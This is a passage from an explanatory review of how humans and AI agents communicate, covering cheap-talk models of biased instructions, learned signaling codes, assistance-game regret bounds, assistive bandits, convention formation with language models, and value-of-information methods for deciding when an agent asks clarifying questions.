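A small bias gives the human no reason to lie when the possible values are far enough apart. Suppose the best speed can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the human has a bias of 0.1, meaning they want a speed 0.1 above the best one. If they are honest, the speed is 0.1 lower than they want. If they exaggerate by one step, it is 0.15 higher than they want, which is worse for them. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium as long as the bias is no more than half a step.

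### What a bias could stand for

When a human instructs an agent, the bias b could be the difference between what the human wants and what the agent has learned to want, as Garrido-Merchán interprets it. Suppose training has left the agent a little too cautious, so that it prefers speeds 0.1 below the human's. In the equilibrium with two messages, the human loses 0.041 on average. Only 0.01 of this comes from the agent's different goal, and the other 0.031 arises because that difference makes their communication vague.

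This agent would do better, even by its own standard, if it could commit to going at whatever speed the human named. It would then always go 0.1 faster than it liked and lose 0.01 instead of 0.031. But an agent that can reconsider after hearing the number will subtract 0.1, and a human who expects this will exaggerate.

People may also exaggerate to an agent that shares their goal but under-reacts. If an agent usually goes at 0.5 and moves only halfway toward the requested speed, a human who wants 0.7 will ask for 0.9. The same human would exaggerate downward when the parcel should go slowly, so this differs from the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model. Since both want the same result, the agent can fix the problem by learning what the human means by 0.9.

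A biased human can still be believable about comparisons. Someone who wants every parcel delivered faster isn't believable about how urgent any one of them is, but may have no reason to lie about which of two is more urgent. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller wants to sell either of two goods and doesn't care which. Praise for both would not inform the buyer, but the seller can truthfully say which one is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer also gains.

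Evidence can also make messages believable without shared interests. A human with a bonus of 70 could show the agent the packing slip for each sturdy parcel. The agent would then deliver those parcels quickly and treat a missing slip as a sign of fragility. Sobel describes the general result, in which everyone with good news proves it, so listeners take silence as bad news.

### Speakers who reveal more than they have to

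People seem to be more honest in cheap talk than the theory predicts. In laboratory versions of the game, they reveal less as the bias grows, but often more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. The mushroom guides likewise gave true values even when exaggerating would have earned their tourists more.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, found the same tendency in language models. They gave eight models the sender's role and told them the state, the bias and the payoff rule. The models usually announced the state plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12 and a true value of 0.5, a model would say 0.62. A listener who notices the pattern can subtract 0.12 to recover the true value. At this bias, the messages carried 82 percent of the information about the state, measured in bits, compared with 18 percent in the most informative equilibrium.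 These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

These models weren't playing an equilibrium, since a sender whose listener subtracts 0.12 would do better to add 0.24. But both sides benefited from not taking this step. The senders' loss was typically about 0.016, compared with 0.050 in the most informative equilibrium. Some of the models could play strategically when prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other models almost never did.

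An agent that assumes equilibrium play can therefore ignore useful information. If the bias is 0.12, the agent would interpret a report of 0.92 as meaning only that the best speed is above 0.26. It would then choose a speed of 0.63, when the best speed was probably 0.80.

### A speaker that learns from its payoffs

Equilibrium theory describes messages that nobody wants to change, but not how players come to use them. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, put a reinforcement learner in the sender's role. There are 21 equally likely states from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, and 21 possible messages. The sender keeps an estimate Q of how well each message works in each state. After every round, it moves the estimate for the message it sent toward the payoff u it received:

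new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × u

The number α sets how fast the sender learns. The sender mostly chooses the message with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy and chooses the best action given the message.

Suppose there is no bias and the sender starts by babbling, which is an equilibrium. By chance, the sender begins to send one message slightly more often when the state is high. The receiver responds to that message with a slightly higher action, which suits high states but not low ones. The sender therefore learns to use the message more in high states and less in low ones. This makes the receiver respond more strongly, so learning moves the players further from babbling.

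Calvano and colleagues prove that if the sender's policy settles and exploration is rare enough, the messages provide at least 98 percent of the possible gain in payoff. In the worst case, the middle state has its own message, and the states on each side fall into groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest groups at the ends. The sender uses a single message for every state from 0.85 to 1, but the receiver's response of 0.925 is never off by more than 0.075. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the gain ranged from 98.0 to 99.5 percent of the possible gain.

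Bits would be a poor measure here. A sender that used one message for states 0 and 1 and another for all other states would convey 0.45 bits, but the receiver would choose 0.5 after either message.

None of the simulations reached 100 percent, even when the sender started out telling the whole truth. The cause is exploration. Suppose a truthful sender picks a random message 20 percent of the time. When the receiver gets "0.9", it must allow for the chance that the message is random, so its best action is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A sender in state 0.9 does better to send "1.0", because the receiver responds to that with 0.9. Once the sender uses the same message for several high states, the receiver can no longer tell them apart. Honesty becomes stable again when exploration is rare, but by then the sender may be stuck with its earlier habits. In simulations where exploration declined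 very slowly, the sender nearly always learned to reveal everything.

Learning never settles when the bias is more than half a step (0.025 here). For example, with a bias of 0.1, the two-message equilibrium leaves 19 words unused. The sender still says them occasionally while exploring, but the receiver learns nothing from them, so it responds with 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 wants a response of 0.5, so it starts using one of these words and the equilibrium breaks down.

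The sender's use of messages then cycles. The sender uses the same message for the highest states. For each lower state, it keeps switching to the message of a state above, and then moves that state to a higher message. The message left behind at the bottom loses its meaning, and the sender starts using it for states near the middle. At any given moment, however, the code comes close to fully revealing the state. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both players earned more than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. Slower exploration helped when there was no bias, but eventually lowered the sender's payoff when there was.

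The receiver benefits from this shifting code only because it always knows the current version. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), both players learned, and at intermediate biases they settled into an equilibrium about as informative as the most or second most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model.

### When the listener is the learner

In Calvano and colleagues' model, the speaker learns, whereas an agent taking instructions is the listener. Their results still hold if the listener also learns, as long as it learns faster than the speaker, so they would apply to an agent that adapts quickly to a human who gradually learns which wording works best. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower listener would get less information, because the speaker would keep exaggerating to correct behavior that had already changed, and communication could collapse into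 babbling.

When the listener explores instead, by sometimes choosing a random speed, the payoff falls, but the human's best message stays the same because the random speed doesn't depend on what the human said. Uncertainty about the human's words is more harmful. An agent that assigns a 20 percent chance that "0.9" is meaningless chooses a speed of 0.82, just like the receiver facing an exploring sender, and the human has the same reason to say "1.0".

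When a listener learns from experience, a speaker's habits can also matter more than any single message. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that when the receiver chooses how to respond to each message based on past rounds, cheap talk becomes equivalent to Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a messaging policy before seeing the state.

Commitment favors honesty in the speed example. A human with a bias of 0.1 would commit to revealing everything, which reduces the human's average loss from 0.041 to 0.01. Commitment can also favor calculated dishonesty. In an example that Garrido-Merchán works through, 30 percent of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who commits to an accurate investigation gets 30 percent of defendants convicted, while one who commits to an investigation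 that also implicates three-sevenths of the innocent gets 60 percent convicted.

The human with a bonus of 70 is in the prosecutor's position. That human would do best to describe all the sturdy parcels and about 84 percent of the fragile ones as sturdy. The agent would be just willing enough to act on that message, so it would deliver 98 percent of parcels quickly and earn 4 on average, the same as with no messages.

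## How human and agent come to share a code

A human with no private bonus has no reason to mislead the agent, but the agent still has to know what the human's signals mean. Suppose the human starts putting red and blue stickers on parcels without explaining them. The agent has to work out what the colors mean from how its deliveries turn out, while the human learns which stickers get the right response.

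### Codes that waste a signal

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, study one of the simplest ways to learn a code. The sender has an urn for each state, with a ball color for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with a ball color for each act. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the matching signal. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the matching act. Both put their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same color to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time.

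With two signals and two equally likely states, this process always leads to a perfect code, as Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009. But when one state is much more common, the players can end up in a babbling equilibrium, where the receiver ignores the signals. Suppose state 1 occurs 90 percent of the time, and the sender is still choosing signals at random. A receiver that always does act 1 earns 0.9 on average, while one that does act 1 after signal A and act 2 after signal B earns only 0.5, so the receiver does better to ignore the signals.

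To escape, the sender would have to signal accurately before doing so brought it any reward. Even if the sender always sends B in state 2, the receiver gains from doing act 2 after B only if the sender sends B in less than a ninth of state 1 cases.

Skyrms reports that populations in which successful behavior spreads can get stuck in babbling if they start close enough to it. Occasional random changes in behavior may free them, depending on how unequal the probabilities are. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that a code has trouble spreading because agents who use it lose payoff whenever they meet a sender whose signals are uninformative.

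With three states, learners can get stuck even if all states are equally likely. The sender may use signals A and B for state 1 and signal C for both states 2 and 3. The receiver then has to guess after C, and the players earn 2/3 instead of 1. The sender can't fix this alone by using B for state 2, because the receiver already takes B to mean state 1. Hu and colleagues prove that urn learning has a positive probability of ending in a code like this.

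*Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) compared learning models from several fields and identified three requirements for reaching a perfect code: information about what the signals refer to, a bias against ambiguity, and some way of losing old information. In the three-state example, a learner could weaken the link between B and state 1 each time A succeeded for that state. If it also forgot old successes, B would eventually become free for state 2.

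### The repeated assistance game

Urn learners aren't guaranteed to find a good code, and their signals don't affect the payoff directly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues design learning methods with such a guarantee, for games in which the human's actions may raise the payoff directly as well as inform the assistant. The human and the assistant play T rounds of the assistance game, and only the human sees the goal in each round.

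The goals may change from round to round in any pattern, as long as the sequence is fixed before play begins. After each round, the human can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned, but the assistant can't, because it never sees the goal and learns only the reward for what it did.

Assistance regret compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen by someone who knows all the goals in advance:

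Regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned)

The players aim for a fraction α of the best total. If α is 1, their target is the total from the best code they could have used. If regret grows more slowly than T, their average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

The players can't find this pair by checking every possibility, except in very small games. With five signals, ten goals and eight assistant actions, there are 320 billion pairs of policies.

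### The value of a codebook

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by choosing only the assistant's policy. This policy is a codebook that lists one response for each human action. Once the codebook is fixed, the human's best policy is easy to find: look up the responses and pick the entry that suits the current goal. The value-of-assistance function gives the resulting reward:

V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ), over all entries (a_H, a_A) in S

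Here S is the codebook, θ is the goal, and each entry pairs a human action with the assistant's response. An empty codebook has a value of 0.

Suppose there are three goals with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each needs a different response from the assistant. The human's signals have no effect of their own. A codebook with one signal is worth at most 0.5, because the assistant can do no better than always serve the most common goal. A codebook with two signals is worth at most 0.8, and one with three is worth at most 1. The gains shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2 because the best codebook covers the most common goals first.

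Returns also diminish when responses overlap. Suppose a human may need help with any of six equally likely repair jobs, and the assistant can bring one of three toolboxes.

| Toolbox | Jobs it is good for |
|---|---|
| Large | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Plumbing | 1, 2, 5 |
| Electrical | 3, 4, 6 |

Adding the plumbing box covers three jobs if the codebook is empty, but only one more if it already has the large box. In general, an entry never adds more value to a codebook after other entries have been added than it would have before. This property, called submodularity, makes good approximations possible.

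The best codebook can be hard to find. If the human has only two signals, assigning them to the plumbing and electrical boxes covers all six jobs. A natural approach, assigning the large box first and then whichever box adds the most jobs, covers only five.

### Why the guarantee stops at 63 percent

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players. When α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, their regret grows more slowly than T, so in the long run the pair earns at least 63 percent of what the best fixed code would have earned on average.

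The missing 37 percent comes from the way the algorithm chooses a codebook. It first gives each possible entry a weight, so it can improve the choice gradually. It then draws one response for each signal, using the weights as probabilities. Suppose ten signals each give a weight of 1/10 to the response that suits a certain goal. The weights add up to 1, as if the codebook were sure to cover the goal, but the probability that all ten independent draws miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With more signals sharing the same total weight, this probability approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent.

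No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every game unless RP = NP. (RP is a class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve without ever giving a false yes. Most complexity theorists believe it is smaller than NP.) The proof uses a larger version of the toolbox problem with k signals. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k boxes cover every job from those in which no k boxes cover more than slightly over 63 percent of the jobs. If two players could learn to earn 70 percent of the best payoff, running their algorithms on a collection would reveal which kind it was. In this problem, the human's signals have no direct effect on the reward, so the limit applies even when signals are pure messages.

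The guarantee can be weak in an easy game. With the three goals above and two signals, the guaranteed minimum is 63 percent of 0.8, or 0.51, just above the 0.5 an assistant would earn by ignoring the human and always serving the most common goal. But the guarantee is a lower limit for every game of a given size, and the algorithms may do better in any particular one.

### A stable human and a fast agent

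So far, one planner has been choosing both policies, but the human and the assistant actually have to learn separately. The planner's algorithm needs only the past goals, so the human can run it alone and play the human's half of each plan. The assistant doesn't see the plan and has to learn its half from the rewards.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret is at most the sum of two main parts. One is the regret of the planner. The other is the assistant's tracking regret, its loss compared with someone who switches to the right responses each time the human changes codes. (A third, small term allows for the chance that the human changes codes unusually often.)

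If the human changes codes S times over T rounds, the assistant's tracking regret is at most on the order of √(T × S), ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. The human's algorithm makes about √T changes, so this part of the regret is at most about √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, that means about 100 changes and a loss of at most the order of 1,000. If the human changed codes every round, the bound would be on the order of T, which is too weak to guarantee anything.

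The human should change signals rarely, and the assistant should quickly give up an old interpretation when it stops earning rewards. Someone who has been marking fragile parcels with red stickers should usually keep doing so, even if another color would be slightly better, because switching would force the assistant to relearn the code. Calvano and colleagues' results on speakers who learn also depended on the listener adapting faster than the speaker.

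The human's algorithm usually keeps the same weights from one round to the next. It also reuses the same random numbers for every draw, so the codebook changes only when the weights do. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action. Any learner with low enough tracking regret works, and it needs only a list of its available actions and the rewards it receives.

The players can reduce their regret to the order of √T if they agree beforehand on a way to announce code changes. They choose a random string of human actions as an alarm. To change codes, the human plays the alarm and then spells out the new codebook. With four human actions, sixteen assistant actions and 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 14 rounds and the codebook takes eight. The chance that the alarm ever occurs by accident is less than 1 in 10,000. The players may get no reward in these 22 rounds, but the assistant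 can then use the new code without trial and error.

No method can improve on √T by more than constant or logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach the faster rate without agreeing on anything first.

All these guarantees fail if the goals can depend on what the players do. With three goals and two signals, the best fixed code earns at least 2/3 on average. But because the players choose their policies independently, an adversary who watches the game can always pick a goal that they will get right at most half the time. They then fall short of the best fixed code by at least 1/6 per round, however long they play. The theorem also doesn't cover a user who tires of whatever the assistant has just brought, though such a user is less hostile than this adversary.

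The theorem also requires a lot of the human, who has to run an optimization algorithm after every round. Experiments would have to show whether people come close to the same behavior without one.

### When the human is still learning what they want

The human in the assistance game knows the goal from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), the human has to discover it. The human plays a multi-armed bandit, whose options are called arms, with help from a robot. In each round:

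1. The human suggests an arm.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave. The robot never sees the reward.

For example, the human and a robot might be trying out ways to organize a desk. The robot moves things but can't tell how comfortable the result is, so the human's suggestions are its only evidence of that.

A human who learns badly alone can be the easiest to help. Suppose each arm pays either 1 or 0, and the human follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, suggesting the same arm again if it just paid and another at random if it didn't. With one arm that pays 90 percent of the time and another that pays 50 percent, someone playing alone by this rule would spend a sixth of all rounds on the worse arm, however long they played, because they would keep leaving the better arm whenever it didn't pay.

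The human's rule reveals every reward to the robot. If the human suggests the arm that the robot just pulled, that arm gave a reward, and if the human suggests another, it didn't. The robot can therefore reconstruct everything the human has seen and use the best known strategy for choosing arms. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as an ideal learner who sees the rewards directly. A human who suggested one arm to mean "reward" and another to mean "no reward" would be just as useful to the robot, even though those suggestions would make no sense as choices.

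They also prove a limit on what the robot can do with uninformative suggestions. If there are N arms and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the human's suggestions so far must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits about which arm is best. With 16 arms and a 10 percent chance of error, this is 2.6 bits.

It is enough for the human to suggest the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm, even if the human doesn't follow a perfectly revealing rule. The robot can then try every arm from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise pull the arm the human has suggested most. The pair's average regret per round goes to zero because the robot makes up for the human's failure to explore.

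Without this exploration, the pair can settle on a worse arm. Suppose the better arm gives a poor reward the first time, and the human stops suggesting it. A robot that assumes the human already knows what they want, and so always pulls the most requested arm, may never try the better one again. The human then cannot learn that the first result was bad luck.

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to help each of several simulated learners, and another to help a human who already knew the best arm but sometimes chose at random. The next table shows how much each kind of help changed the total reward.

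| How the human chooses | Robot trained for this human | Robot that assumes the human already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Best arm so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favors arms that could still prove good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index (the best of these when alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of about 7 alone and 3.5 with help. The Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy, had a regret of 3.2 without help. Across twelve versions of the simulated human, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more bits of information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Simulated humans that chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

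A robot trained for the wrong model of the human was often worse than no robot at all. Training it for a human who picks the best arm so far, with some random choices, was fairly safe and helped all four of the weaker learners.

The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift also depends on the robot being able to overrule the human. When the two took turns pulling arms, or the robot could learn only by letting the human pull, every switch to a worse arm lost reward. All the humans were simulated, so the results show which habits would help a robot but not how many people have them.

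In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn about someone's preferences just by watching them learn. They assume that the person's average regret goes to zero, as it would for someone who eventually settles on their favorite kind of film. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always recommends the person's last choice then loses at most 1 more in total than the person does.

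No observer can be sure of recovering the full reward function. If someone ends up watching only thrillers, an observer can tell that they like thrillers best, but not whether they prefer comedies to westerns. The observer can learn how much the person likes each genre if the person keeps choosing every genre, with a higher probability for those they like more. Occasionally choosing a less preferred genre informs the observer but lowers the person's own payoff.

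### Coordinating with opposite meanings

Two partners can also earn the full payoff even if they use signals differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), pairs of simulated agents played a game with two states and two acts, taking turns as sender and receiver. Both agents saw the signal and the reward, but the sender never saw the receiver's act, the receiver never saw the state, and neither knew in advance which act was right for which state.

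After 10,000 rounds, the pairs always earned the full reward. In about half of the 1,000 runs, however, they had developed a code like this one:

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | Takes X to mean | Takes Y to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | X | Y | green | red |
| Second agent | Y | X | red | green |

Each agent interprets the other's messages perfectly, but the two agents send messages in opposite codes, so each would misinterpret its own. This happens because each agent learns to speak and to listen separately, and nothing in the rewards requires it to use the same code for both.

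Kondylidis and colleagues then added a third agent. Pairs with a shared code learned to work with the new agent, while those with opposite codes could not adapt. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward across all runs was only 0.8, where a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

When three agents learned together from the start, they nearly always reached a shared code. If the first agent uses X for red, the second and third must both take X to mean red, so the second must also use X for red when it speaks to the third. Because the second agent uses the same code with the first, the first must also take X to mean red. This argument requires every agent to talk to every other. When two of the three never met during learning, the misunderstandings returned in about half of the rounds.

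A human and an agent who work only with each other could develop a code in which the same colour means different things depending on who uses it. A red sticker that the human puts on a parcel might mean "fragile", while a red light from the agent means "sturdy", and both would respond correctly until a colleague joined them. Such a mismatch is less likely if the human can see what the agent does with each parcel. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest developing the code with a third partner, who can leave once the meanings are settled.

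### People and language models

Human partners usually develop a shared code quickly, even for things without names. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether people do this as well with the language model GPT-5. Partners took turns describing one of ten abstract figures so the other could pick it out. They described each figure five times over the game and learned after every turn whether the choice was right.

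| Partners | Correct choices at first | Correct choices at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

Pairs of people first used about 20 words to describe a figure, but soon agreed on short names such as "the ice skater". Pairs of GPT-5 copies kept using long geometric descriptions, but they repeated them closely and almost never failed by the end. Pairs of one person and one model did worst. People often proposed names that the model didn't adopt. When the model described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its last description if that description had worked than if it had failed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recommend the opposite, that whoever sends the signals should keep them stable.

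Jones and colleagues then told the model to use short comparisons and shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and the mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but remained much less accurate than pairs of people. Long descriptions were therefore only part of the problem, and the researchers suggest that the model and the person may also see different things in the same figure. They ran the first experiment in October 2025 with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort, so newer models may do better.

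Training can help models develop a shared code with their partners. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that models without special training often used longer messages as a game went on and introduced new words for things they had already named. Further training made their messages shorter and more consistent. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models to make themselves understood with short messages. In games with human listeners, the model's descriptions of photographs became 41 percent shorter while success rose by 16 percent. By the fourth time an image came up, people responded 52 percent faster than they did to a model that didn't adapt. The model spoke and the person listened in these games, so whether the same training would help a model learn the shorthand of a person instructing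 it remains untested.

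## When the agent should ask instead of acting

So far, the human has decided when to send a message, but the agent can also request one by asking a question. Reading and answering a question takes the human's time, which lowers the payoff they share. The agent should therefore ask only if the expected value of information, the average payoff the answer would add, is greater than the payoff lost by asking.

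Suppose each question in the parcel example carries a penalty of 1. An agent that asks whether the parcel is fragile earns 9.4 − 1 = 8.4 on average, while one that acts without asking delivers slowly and earns 4. Asking about fragility is worthwhile at any penalty below 5.4. Asking for the shelf number is never worthwhile if there is any penalty.

Whether the agent should ask depends on how much a mistake would lose as well as how sure the agent is. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should ask whenever the probability of fragility is between 1.6 and 83 percent. An agent that is 98 percent sure the parcel is sturdy should still ask, because a mistake would lose 64. An agent that is 85 percent sure the parcel is fragile should just deliver it slowly, because asking would gain at most 6. Asking only when less than 90 percent sure would be the wrong choice in both cases.

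*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can be valuable because it authorizes the agent to do something. An answer that doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its actions can't be worth asking for.

### Acting first and waiting for a correction

Now suppose the human watches the agent set off and can stop a fast delivery of a fragile parcel before anything breaks. Stopping it costs 1, and the agent then delivers the parcel slowly. An agent that starts every delivery quickly earns

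0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 9.3

This is better than the 8.4 from asking, because asking makes the human answer a question about every parcel, when the agent only needs correcting about one in ten.

Acting first loses its advantage if the human misses too many mistakes. If the human stops a share c of the wrong deliveries, acting first earns 3 + 6.3c, which is more than the 8.4 from asking only when c is above 86 percent. If the human catches half of them, asking earns much more.

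### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) to make this comparison in ordinary conversation. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. It was Edmund Gwenn in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. At each turn, REVOIR has a language model carry out these steps:

1. List up to five guesses at what the user means, and rate from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
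2. Draft the answer it would give now and score it against each guess. The weighted average of the scores is the value of acting.
3. Propose five questions. For each one, simulate the user's reply under every guess, revise the weights, draft a new answer and score it. The average score minus the cost of the question and the reply is the value of asking.
4. Ask the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise, answer.

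If the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of acting includes a second attempt:

value of acting = score now + P(correction) × (score after correction − cost of correction)

REVOIR sets the probability of a correction to 1 minus the probability of the assistant's most likely guess about what the user means. An assistant that is 60 percent sure of its guess therefore expects a correction 40 percent of the time. This amounts to assuming that users object whenever the assistant guesses wrong.

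The costs depend on word budgets, which in the main tests were 100 words for the agent's messages and 50 for the user's. The cost was zero within the budget, then rose steadily and reached 1 at twice the budget.

### Ambiguous questions

The first test used questions with several possible meanings, each with its own reference answer. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The next table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct is a common prompting method that has a model write a line of reasoning before each step, and REIGN is a version of REVOIR that values information gain instead of better answers.

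| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – | – |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
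| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, as the parcel example suggests it should. ReAct and the method that asked until it was fairly certain both asked more. When corrections are counted too, REVOIR needed less from the user at all but the smallest of the seven budgets tested.

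The differences in score are small. A model that paraphrased the reference answer scored only 0.619, so there was little room to improve on answering immediately. With this small model, REVOIR did no better than ReAct for the same number of questions when the first answer was final. With two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it beat every version of ReAct.

REIGN asked more questions because it continued until it had identified what the user meant, whether or not that would improve the answer. It gives a question that separates two guesses about the user's meaning the same value whether those guesses call for completely different answers or nearly identical ones. The test probably understates this weakness, since the model was prompted to merge any guesses that the same answer would satisfy.

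Ordinary reasoning did not lead models to ask at the right times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to better answer the question as it stood, without considering whether to ask what the user meant. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests this may be because developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask them. The tendency isn't specific to ReAct. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark on which ten language models asked too little, and the problem grew as conversations went on.

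An agent can sometimes cover several meanings at once instead of asking which one the user meant. When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. With some reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than every method that asked questions with the same model. However, the scoring didn't penalize length, even though a user would have to read four answers to find the one they wanted. Covering every meaning is also impossible when the actions are incompatible, such as delivering the same parcel at two different speeds.

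### Preparing breakfast

In the second test, a benchmark called ADAPT, an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The agent's score is the share of these preferences it satisfies. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. The figures are for "unseen" users, whose preferences were not among the examples available to any method.

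| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 58.8 percent of "seen" users' preferences, compared with 44.1 percent for the fine-tuned model. In both cases, REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for unseen users is the fairer measure, because REVOIR's examples included the preferences of the seen users it was serving.

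How an agent represents its uncertainty can matter as much as its rule for when to ask. The version of REVOIR in the table tracks a separate probability for each preference. A version that used the same rule but weighed a few complete lists of preferences, without examples, satisfied only 33 to 36 percent, no better than ReAct.

### Higher stakes justify more questions

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same comparison with a fixed cost c for each question:

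net value of a question = expected payoff after the answer − expected payoff of acting now − c

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. It acts when no question has a net value above zero.

They tested this on four tasks. Two were versions of Twenty Questions, in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a payoff of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a payoff of 10. In the third task, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped online from a vague request such as "buy a t-shirt". The next table gives GPT-4.1's payoffs after subtracting 0.05 per question. The first column combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20.

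| Method | Twenty Questions | Flights | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Told to ask when needed | 2.89 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 8.30 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 7.84 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Value of information | 9.07 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Dong and colleagues tried several fixed numbers and thresholds for each task, and the table shows the best ones. Their own method needed no such tuning, and they report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. In shopping, where questions helped little, never asking did slightly better.

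The stakes affect how many questions the agent asks, as two games show. In a diagnosis game, the agent was 90 percent confident in the wrong disease after nine questions. An agent with a 90 percent threshold would have stopped there, but with a payoff of 10 at stake, this agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70. It kept asking and reached the correct diagnosis after thirteen questions. In an animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55 percent confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold method needed seventeen questions to reach the same answer.

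The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing Twenty Questions, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, though the lead was only 0.26 in a fuller set of results for the same setting. It trailed by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where never asking was best. An agent with accurate estimates can't do worse on average by following this rule than by never asking, so Gemini must have overestimated the value of the answers.

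### Users who let mistakes stand

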